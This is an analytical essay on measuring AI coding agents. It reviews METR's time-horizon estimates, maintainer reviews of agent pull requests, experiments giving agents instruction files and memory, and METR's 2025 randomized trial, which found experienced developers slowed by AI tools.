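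Another of their results is more reassuring about the trend. They plotted each agent's ability, α, against its release date, and after rescaling, the chart was almost identical to METR's chart of horizons. Ability depends mainly on which tasks the agents solve, so the shape of the progress doesn't depend much on the exact human times, although the conversion into hours does.

Extending the trend into the future is harder. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits four growth curves to the data from METR's enlarged suite. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody can assume the relationship between human time and difficulty will stay close to a straight line on tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest METR had at the time.

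### METR's November 2026 update

METR added points to its old chart until May 2026, ending with Claude Mythos. By then some of its staff doubted that the suite could still measure new agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. The essay says METR might struggle to write similar new tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

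Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results on November 20, with an assessment of public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main figures, crediting the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

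A work week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the old suite, so the new figure depends heavily on the added tasks. Newsroom America describes these as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals. Measuring them directly would take a lot of human time. If four people each attempted the same 100-hour task, they would need 400 hours in total, about a sixth of all the human time behind the 2025 paper.

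Anyone estimating such a time also has to decide whose time to estimate. A newcomer to a three-week project has learned a good deal about it by the second week, so a newcomer's time and an insider's may be proportionally closer than they were on METR's five-minute fixes. But if the project is inside a large existing codebase, the newcomer might stay behind throughout. An estimator who pictures an experienced specialist will give a shorter time than one who pictures a contractor, which will shorten the agents' horizons.

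The recent doubling time is sensitive to this choice. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about sixteen and a half months after o3. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours is about four and a half doublings, or one every 3.7 months, which is close to the reported rate even though the two figures come from different suites. If the estimates for the longest tasks are twice as long as they should be, Astra's horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is 4.8 months. If they are half as long as they should be, the doubling time is 3 months. A twofold error would not be unusual for estimates of this kind, given how far off the SWE-bench annotators were on easy issues.

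Kinniment and colleagues also gave the models tasks that require judgment. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal reports that OpenAI has found a similar weakness in its own data. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

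One likely reason is that AI companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR's older tasks were all scored automatically, so they came from the kind of work where this training helps most. METR says it's hard to write automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate how well models perform in real use.

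Missing context could explain part of the poor result on designing evaluations. Whether a new evaluation is useful to METR depends on what METR already has, what it has tried and abandoned, and which risks it wants to measure next. METR's researchers already know this. A skilled outsider might also submit a competent design that METR had no use for. If outsiders attempted the same task with the same instructions as the models, their results would show how much of the failure came from poor judgment and how much from not knowing what METR needed.

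## Agents' code in real repositories

Besides knowing where to look for a bug, a maintainer knows what her project expects of a change beyond working code, such as which tests to add, how to document the change and which existing functions to reuse. Automated tests check few of these expectations. In August 2025 METR measured how much tests miss by scoring an agent's solutions with tests and then reviewing them as pull requests.

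### Passing the tests without being mergeable

The tasks were 18 issues from two open-source projects whose developers had taken part in METR's trial of AI tools. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR chose issues whose original fixes included tests, and hid those tests from the agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with basic tools for editing files and running commands.

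It passed the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%. METR's staff then reviewed one solution for each of 15 issues. Four of these had passed the tests, but the reviewers judged none of the 15 ready to merge. (With so few solutions, a true rate as high as 18% could still produce zero.) They sorted the defects into five kinds:

| Defect | Among 11 solutions that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
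|---|---|---|
| Core behavior wrong or missing | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

Every solution had at least three of these defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a solution mergeable, or 26 minutes if it already passed the tests. By that estimate, starting from the agent's draft would cut the maintainers' usual 1.3 hours roughly in half, not counting the time to read the draft. The estimates are very rough, though, because METR's staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, made them by comparing each solution with the human one.

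Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% success rate is closer to what the maintainers' times predict than to what contractors' times probably would. The model had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's main tasks. With a β of 0.8, the logistic formula predicts 45% success on a task that takes maintainers 1.3 hours. If contractors needed five times as long, their times would predict 18%, just below METR's interval. On METR's own issues, however, the contractors' times fit better.

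Scoring probably explains much of the difference. METR gave full marks on its own issues only for mergeable code, and by that standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero here. The maintainers' 1.3 hours also included writing tests and documentation, which the hidden tests did not check. Some stdlib-js issues require only one small function and link to a similar one, so contractors might have needed far less than five times as long.

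In a footnote, METR suggests that these tasks might be easier than benchmark tasks of the same length, because contractors' times tend to overstate how long work takes. That seems backwards. If contractors are slower, a task that takes a maintainer an hour involves more work than one that takes a contractor an hour, so it should be harder.

### Project standards and plain mistakes

When an agent's code gets the core behavior wrong, the cause is usually a plain mistake. One Hypothesis issue was a request for the library to generate examples for a new kind of Python type. Users can register their own rule for generating examples of a type, but the agent's code ignored those rules and failed two of the tests. The agent had already been given the most useful thing an insider knew, because a maintainer had commented on the issue that the fix should work much like the existing code for a similar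 type, and had linked to that code.

A stdlib-js task shows the other kind of defect. The issue asked for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed all 26 tests, but it counted characters with new code instead of the project's existing function, and it added redundant input checks. Its test coverage, documentation and formatting were also inadequate. METR estimated that fixing all this would take 15 minutes. An excellent JavaScript programmer new to the project could easily have made the same mistakes, because the issue didn't mention any of these standards.

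Formatting errors are harder to classify. Each project sets its own formatting rules, but a program can check them, and METR instructed the agent to run any such checks it found. An agent that still leaves formatting errors has failed to follow an instruction or to use a tool. Missing tests are also partly a general failing, since any experienced developer expects to write some, though how many depends on the project.

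Sometimes the issue did leave something out. Another stdlib-js task asked for a function that runs a given operation on each item in a list, but the issue didn't specify what the function should return. The maintainers' version returns nothing, while the agent's returns the list, which METR accepted. Otherwise, METR's staff believed that none of the 18 tasks needed private knowledge, because both projects discuss their work in public and document it well. The issues didn't state the standards, but the agent could have learned most of them by reading the repository.

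Some of these defects may be less common now. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares pull requests made with agents' help to human-written ones in the same projects. The tests that agents add resemble the developers' own, with no detectable difference in how well they cover the new code. But agents are less likely than developers to update or delete existing tests. The comparison can't show how an agent would do alone, since the people using the agents may have asked for better tests or rewritten them.

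### Maintainers review solutions to SWE-bench Verified

In March 2026 METR published a larger study with maintainers as reviewers. Two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool) reviewed solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing.

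METR adjusted the models' acceptance rates for how often reviewers accepted human work. It mixed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, with the models' solutions and didn't tell the reviewers which were which. The reviewers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its solutions accepted thus gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores and 35 points higher than their unadjusted acceptance rates.

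Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good solutions that reviewers reject, but not for bad ones that they accept. If q is the share of solutions that are good and f is the rate at which reviewers accept bad ones, the acceptance rate is

a = 0.68q + f(1 − q)

METR's adjustment sets f to zero, which assumes that reviewers accept no bad solutions. For a model with a 34% acceptance rate, this gives an adjusted score, q, of 50%. If reviewers accept a tenth of bad solutions, q is only 41%. The 68% figure, based on 47 fixes, is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the same model's adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

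Knowing who wrote the code can also influence a reviewer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests, in which knowing the maintainers and having worked with the project before raised acceptance more than including tests did. METR's reviewers didn't know who or what had written each solution, though they may have recognized some old fixes or guessed from the code's style. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

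Reviewers rejected some solutions because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others only for poor code quality, which includes ignoring the project's standards. They accepted hardly more solutions from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

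The stricter standard has a large effect on time horizons. METR calculated them from the same human times, the SWE-bench annotators' estimates, first using test results and then using the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | 50% time horizon by tests | By maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
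| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

If β is 0.8, halving the success rate from 70% to 35% at every length near the horizon would make the horizon about six times shorter. METR warns that these figures are less stable than its main ones because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. It is confident that tests overstate the horizon, but not that the gap is growing. Scores under the maintainers' standard rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

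The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't revise after feedback. The human fixes were finished work, and most developers revise their changes in response to reviewers before a project merges them. A fairer comparison would use people's first drafts. Review is also one of the main ways that newcomers learn a project's standards, so agents that get no review miss this context as well as a second chance, though each round of comments takes up the maintainer's time. METR stresses that it isn't claiming that agents can't write mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

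Both METR studies cover few projects. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) finds that the time projects take to accept or reject a pull request has 1.76 times as much variance between repositories for agents' work as for people's. The tasks in the two METR studies also differ greatly in size. The human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines in the March study and more than 500 in the August study, which may partly explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so badly in the latter.

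### Giving agents instruction files

If agents fail because they lack information about a project, supplying it should help. If it doesn't, the cause must be how agents find or use information, or a lack of skill. Many projects already try to supply this information in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read before starting work. According to the census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 86% of projects with such instructions use them to describe the project, 74% include rules about code conventions, and 73% include rules about building the software.

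In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted every task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by the agent's own software. A solution had to pass hidden tests. The costs in the table are for running the model on one task.

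| Model | No file | Developers' file | Generated file | Cost without file | Cost with developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 70% | 65% | $1.15 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 68% | 68% | $0.38 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54% | 56% | 51% | $0.18 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 46% | 54% | 47% | $0.13 | $0.15 |

The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by about a fifth. Generated files lowered success by about 2 points, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23%. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, where only generated files were available, success again hardly changed.

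The agents did read the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code. But descriptions of how the project was organized didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. This suggests that much of their content was useful, but that agents could already find it elsewhere in the repository.

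A side experiment in the same paper, run to check the method, showed a much larger effect. A language model rewrote the descriptions of SWE-bench tasks in more detail, stating the expected behavior precisely. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57% to 71%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30% to 47%. The model writing the descriptions had seen the correct fix and may have given useful hints, although it was told not to reveal the solution. Even so, details about the particular task seem to matter far more than general facts about the project. All 138 tasks in the main experiment had similarly detailed descriptions, so the instruction files had less missing information to supply than they would in ordinary work.

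Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used newer models and the descriptions developers had written for their own pull requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects and GPT-5.5 attempted 17, with three attempts per task under each condition. Claude passed 53% of the time without a context file, 56% with the whole file in its instructions, and 56% when it could look up topics in a set of project notes. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 59%, 57% and 53%. None of these differences is larger than chance would produce. But the study is small, and Khatri calculates that it would miss even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

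Khatri also examined solutions that failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge. This is convincing for one solution, in which the agent built an entire optimization but introduced a bug. It is less convincing for a task that required keeping a login token from expiring. The agent renewed the token after a request failed, whereas the project wanted it renewed beforehand. Khatri calls this a poor design choice, but a maintainer might say the agent lacked knowledge that everyone on the project has. Whichever explanation is right, the instruction file didn't help, and Claude's success rate on that task fell from two in three without a file to one in three with it.

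Claude finished about 23% sooner with one file, which warned that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes to run. It ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. A maintainer would already know how long the tests take, but a newcomer would have to run them to find out. The file had no effect on whether the solutions were right, and the time saving could be chance because only five tasks came from that project.

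### Teaching agents a project's conventions

Hidden tests can't show whether instructions help an agent meet the standards METR's reviewers cared about. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured those standards directly on 121 tasks from six Python projects. They wrote automated checks for 160 of the projects' norms, including rules about tests, documentation, change logs and formatting. Their system, RepoNorm, searches a repository for norms, checks each against the code and the project's history, and gives the agent pages organized by the files each norm covers.

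Their example from Jinja, a tool for filling in text templates, shows why agents might need this. The contributor guide in Jinja's repository explicitly requires an entry in the change log. An agent added a feature, wrote tests, updated the documentation in the code and passed all 171 hidden checks, but didn't update the change log.

| Model | Contribution rules followed, without and with RepoNorm | Tests passed | Tests passed and every norm followed |
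|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% → 49% | 60% → 69% | 3% → 8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% → 43% | 45% → 52% | 2% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25% → 33% | 31% → 36% | 1% → 2% |

All three models followed clearly more of the contribution rules with RepoNorm. Their gains on the hidden tests could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. General documentation generated from the same code by another program barely changed compliance, though two of the three models passed more tests with it. Since the agents could read the repository in every condition, RepoNorm mostly gave them information they already had access to, in a form easier to find and apply. This suggests that finding the rules is part of the problem, but it can't be the whole problem, because the models still broke more than half of the rules even when these were collected for them.

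The standard in the last column is very strict. About eight norms applied to each task, so an agent that follows three-quarters of norms overall will miss at least one on almost every task. A maintainer might add a missing line to the change log herself in a minute. He and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help write the checks, but the models they tested were small and cheap. A stronger model might read the contributor guide without being prompted.

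An instruction to use a tool may be easier to follow than one about how to write the code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) makes this point about the evidence from Gloaguen and colleagues, who counted the tools agents ran and didn't check whether the finished code obeyed each rule. It also cites Watanabe and colleagues' finding that agents' pull requests need substantial revision to meet project conventions.

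### Letting agents learn from past changes

Maintainers learn much of what they know by working on earlier issues, and researchers have tried to give agents the same experience. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had an agent solve earlier tasks from a project in order and then attempt a later one with a record of that work. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the later tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers blocked websites where the agent might look up the original fix. It solved 93% of the tasks with open web access and 73% without it.

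On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it succeeded 35% of the time with no record of earlier work. With A-Mem, a program that stores and organizes such records, it succeeded 40% of the time when all the earlier tasks were related to the new one. Memory turned about 11% of attempts from failures into successes and about 6% from successes into failures. Chen and colleagues found that the new failures mostly came from reusing an old solution without checking whether it still applied. Records of unrelated tasks tended to make this worse.

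*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests separately whether useful experience helps an agent and whether memory programs can find that experience. Its 111 tasks were chosen because a summary of past work had already helped one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on them, so the selection favors memory. When five other models received the same summaries, their success rates rose by 0 to 4.5 points, and none of the gains was statistically clear. When memory programs had to choose what to supply from the project's history, 11 of 12 combinations of model and program did no better than having no memory. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) reports a better result for its own system, MemCoder, whose gains were larger and steadier when a language model had organized the project's past changes than when the agent received them raw.

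Experience improved the agents' efficiency more than their success rate. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, giving the agent the complete records of up to 35 earlier tasks cut its work from 185 steps to 113, while success rose only from 35% to 40%. The agent had to process about five times as much text, so fewer steps didn't necessarily mean less computation. METR's maintainers were at least five times as fast as its contractors on the issues they both attempted. That is a much bigger advantage than the agent gained, though steps and minutes aren't directly comparable.

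Albanie expected agents to gain most of what people gain from onboarding if they had the same material. The gains so far are much smaller, but the experiments used open-source projects and gave agents rules, documentation and records of past code changes, without the chat threads, emails and plans he had in mind.

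## The 2025 randomized trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 to test whether an agent that can't write mergeable code alone might still save time for a maintainer who knows the project and can correct its mistakes.

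### The developers and their tasks

METR looked for active contributors to large, popular projects. The 16 developers in the results had a great deal of context on their repositories. They had worked on them for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 commits (saved changes to the code). The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. They included the main compiler for the Haskell programming language, scikit-learn, stdlib-js and Hypothesis.

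Each developer listed bugs, features and other improvements that they wanted to work on anyway, and split large jobs into tasks of about two hours or less where possible. For each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool or none. When it was not, the developer could still use search engines but no generative AI, including language-model autocomplete.

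METR paid the developers $150 an hour and gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent that can search a repository, edit files and run commands. Most used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers defined their tasks before randomization, so they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can increase without anyone getting more done.

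### How METR measured the effect

Developers reported their active working time on each task, which excluded days spent waiting for a reviewer. They reported the time up to opening a pull request, including understanding the problem and writing tests, separately from the time spent on changes after a reviewer's comments. The total is therefore the time to produce work that the project would accept.

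METR estimated the effect of AI with this regression:

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

T is the time the task took, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty. δ is how strongly that forecast predicts T, α is a constant that sets the general level, and ε covers everything else that affects the time. The percentage change in completion time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

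Including the forecast matters because the coin flips happened to assign slightly harder tasks to the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A simple comparison of average times shows a 34% slowdown, and adjusting for the difference in forecasts reduces it to about 22%. The regression reduces it to 19% because it uses the logarithms of the times, which gives less weight to a few very long tasks.

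### The slowdown and what people expected

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, offering most of them up to $50 for accuracy.

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% shorter |
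| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with AI and afterwards believed they had needed 80. They actually needed about 119.

METR (2025), in a note on how it communicated the result, says the trial's evidence for this gap between belief and measurement is stronger than its evidence for the slowdown. The interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, but even its lower end is far from a 20% speedup. METR also expects the gap to apply in more settings than the 19% slowdown. It considered making the gap its headline, but decided that the slowdown was real and should be reported clearly, partly because it was in some tension with METR's own work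 on time horizons.

The developers had little to base their final estimates on. Nobody did the same task twice, so they had to imagine how long each task would have taken otherwise. The exit survey asked for one estimate for all their tasks, and METR held the exit interviews between a day and six weeks after a developer's last task. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time. But others noticed no difference in effort, and METR couldn't tell whether the developers were knowingly trading speed for ease. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

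The developers were wrong about how much AI helped overall, but they were better at judging which tasks suited it. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings (a third or more). The slowdown grew steadily as the forecast savings shrank. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take also matched the actual times reasonably well, with correlations of about 0.6.

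### Where the time went

METR had people label what the developers were doing in their screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. After it excluded recordings with technical faults, cheating or large disagreements with the reported times, 74 remained, totaling 84 hours. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and spent some of their time writing prompts, waiting for output and reading it. They were also idle slightly more often.

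On tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting. Together these come to 13%, before counting the time spent on prompts. When a task takes 19% longer, about 16% of its total time is extra, so the overhead of using AI was large enough to account for most of the slowdown. The time saved on writing code didn't make up for it. This comparison is approximate because METR labeled the shorter recordings first.

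Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They concluded that five probably contributed, six probably didn't, and the evidence on the other ten was unclear. The five likely ones rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expected too much from AI | Forecasts and later estimates compared with measured times | The false belief is well measured, but its effect on their behavior is inferred |
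| AI output was unreliable | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often made major changes to AI code | Its poor quality is well documented, but nobody measured how much of the slowdown it caused |
| Developers already knew the work well | A larger slowdown on familiar kinds of tasks | A direct comparison, but on few tasks |
| Repositories were large and complex | Developers' comments and comparisons with other trials | Conjecture |
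| AI lacked unwritten knowledge | Developers' comments | Conjecture |

Excessive optimism matters because the developers were free to stop using AI if they realized it was slowing them down, so a slowdown could last only if they didn't notice it. Overestimating AI wastes more time when it is unreliable. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used.

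### The evidence about context

Before each task in the second half of the study, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5 and how much they would need documentation or other references. AI slowed them down more on types of task they knew well or could do from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence and warn that the trial was too small to test many such differences reliably.

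The ratings are also an imperfect measure of context. A developer can know a project thoroughly without ever having done a particular type of task, or the reverse. One participant estimated that AI had saved three hours on a task involving Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares code. Knowledge of Git hooks, like knowledge of port forwarding, is general rather than specific to a project. Another participant lacked context about the project itself. Cursor found a testing function in the developer's own repository that the developer hadn't known existed. Even people who have worked on a large project for years haven't seen all of it, so AI can give them some of the help it would give a newcomer.

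The trial had no newcomers to compare with, so it can't show directly that insiders gain less from AI. Becker and colleagues point to earlier trials on small, artificial tasks. In one, by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI assistance were 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a task that required no knowledge of an existing project. They used a weaker model than METR's developers did, so a worse model can't explain METR's worse result. But the web server also resembled a lot of code in the model's training data, and a program checked the result, whereas METR's developers had to satisfy a human reviewer. Any of these differences could have made AI more useful in the earlier trial.

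The case for repository size depends on the same comparison. One developer said that AI introduced as many errors as it fixed during a large reorganization of the code. Another said that AI edited random parts of a file, and thought the file's length was the cause. These accounts are believable, but Becker and colleagues don't compare the slowdown in larger and smaller repositories. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, since most of the repositories had only one developer in the trial.

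The comments about unwritten knowledge come closest to what METR means by context. One participant said the AI often behaved like a new contributor and chose the wrong place to make a change. Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. The developer knew what data the code would handle in practice but found this very hard to explain to the model.

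This may have slowed the developers down, but the trial doesn't show by how much, because METR didn't try giving the AI the missing information. Later experiments with instruction files suggest that supplying general facts about a project does little to improve agents' success rates. But a file like that may not mention an odd line of code that nobody should delete, which the maintainer might not think of until she sees that the AI has removed it.

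### How well the result holds up

With only 16 developers, the measured slowdown could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues got similar intervals when they accounted for similarities among each developer's tasks. A method that also treated the developers as a random sample gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at 2%, so it wouldn't need to widen much to include zero. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large speedups expected, but weaker evidence that AI slowed these developers down at all.

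Results for individual developers are much less certain. *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, finished his tasks 38% faster with AI. He thinks the others were slower because of how they approached the tools, not because they lacked skill. A model often seems close to a solution, so a developer keeps prompting it when she should give up. He advises setting a time limit, starting new conversations often, and choosing a model to suit the job. He finds that models write tests well but handle low-level code for graphics chips badly.

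Anthony's account illustrates how over-optimism can waste time, but his speedup is weak evidence that his methods work. The developers averaged about 15 tasks each, so the margin of error for one developer is roughly four times as wide as for the whole trial. By that estimate, a measured speedup of 38% could reflect a true effect anywhere from a two-thirds reduction in time to a 15% slowdown. Even if AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, about five of the 16 would have appeared faster with AI by chance, and four did in the trial.

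Many critics thought the developers had too little experience with the tools. Willison suspects that the tools have a steep learning curve, in a blog post named after the paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic training and occasional tips.

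The data don't support this explanation strongly, but they don't rule it out. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made little difference. The paper's chart shows a speedup of about 25% for the only developer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had mistakenly underreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduces the group's speedup to about zero. Two developers are too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do.

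Recht (2025) makes a more technical criticism in *Are developers finally out of a job*. The usual analysis of a randomized trial assumes that each task's outcome depends only on whether that task was in the AI group. Recht argues that this doesn't hold here, because tasks can affect one another. He has a point, since each developer did all their tasks in one project, sometimes worked on several tasks at once, and chose the order after learning which ones allowed AI.

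These effects could distort the result in either direction. If AI explains part of the codebase during one task, the developer may do the next task faster without AI, which would exaggerate the slowdown. Developers who save their freshest hours for tasks without AI would also exaggerate it. But if letting AI write the code leaves a developer knowing less about it, later tasks without AI would take longer, which would hide some of the slowdown. No developer told METR that they had scheduled their tasks this way, but METR couldn't observe their whole working day and lists task order among the factors whose effect is unclear.

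According to the developers, the tasks were ordinary work for these projects, though smaller than average. They didn't include jobs such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Small, clearly defined tasks are easier for both AI and experts, so it isn't obvious which way this affects the result. People who rely heavily on AI may have been reluctant to join a trial that barred them from using it on half their tasks. One participant said afterwards that he probably wouldn't take part again for that reason.

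Developers may also have done more work on a task when AI was available. With AI, they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and more code isn't necessarily better. If some of the extra code was useful, the slowdown overstates the loss of productivity. But the developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the rest.

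METR ran several checks on the timings:

| Check | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Excluding 25 early tasks that METR randomized by a different method | 20% |
| Only developers who used similar code editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Times from screen recordings, for tasks that had them | 25% |
| Developers' reported times for the same tasks | 24% |
| Only developers who left no assigned task unfinished by accident | 21% |
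| Unreviewed tasks given an extra hour without AI and none with it | 14% |

The last check deliberately biases the comparison heavily in AI's favor. About 12% of tasks had no completed review when the study ended. For these, METR's main estimate filled in the average time for changes after review, which was 9 minutes without AI and 15 with it. The check instead assigns an hour to tasks done without AI and no time to tasks done with it, yet a slowdown remains.

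Paying by the hour gave developers little reason to hurry. Becker, the trial's lead author, acknowledges this in his talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025) but says he saw no convincing sign of it in the recordings. Slow work would create a measured slowdown only if it were more common on tasks where AI was allowed. Cheating was rare, with three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. In about 16% of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, the developer never prompted a model, so the trial measures the effect of access to AI, not of using it every time.

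The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, with models that were close to the best then available. Outdated tools therefore can't explain the original result, but the models' age limits how far it applies now. Becker and colleagues wrote at the time that more reliable or faster AI might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### How a long horizon and a slowdown can coexist

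A time horizon describes how often an agent succeeds alone. The trial measured how much time a person saves by having access to an agent, which depends on how quickly the person could do the work without it. Becker's talk describes how, when an expert already knows the solution and only has to type it in, explaining the task to an AI adds work.

Suppose a developer gives a task to an agent, checks the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. Her average time is

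c + pr + (1 − p)T

where T is her time without AI, p is the agent's chance of success, c is the time she spends on prompting, waiting and checking, and r is the time she needs to tidy up a successful attempt. She saves time only if c is less than p(T − r). A smaller T leaves less time to save, even if the agent is just as capable.

In the earlier example, a repair takes the maintainer 20 minutes and a newcomer two hours. An agent with a 2-hour horizon succeeds at it half the time. If the maintainer spends 14 minutes on prompting, waiting and checking, does the repair herself when the agent fails, and has nothing to tidy when it succeeds, her average time is 14 + 0.5 × 20 = 24 minutes, 20% longer than without the agent.

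The newcomer probably needs longer to check the agent's work. METR's contractors took a little over twice as long as its maintainers to judge a solution, so suppose the newcomer's overhead is 28 minutes. Her average time is then 28 + 0.5 × 120 = 88 minutes, 27% less than without the agent. Both people used the same agent on the same repair, and the agent's horizon was accurate.

The agent would have to succeed 70% of the time for the maintainer to break even. With the β of 0.6 from the earlier example, that requires a horizon of about eight hours. The agent's horizon would need to be four times as long before using the agent saved her any time on a 20-minute repair.

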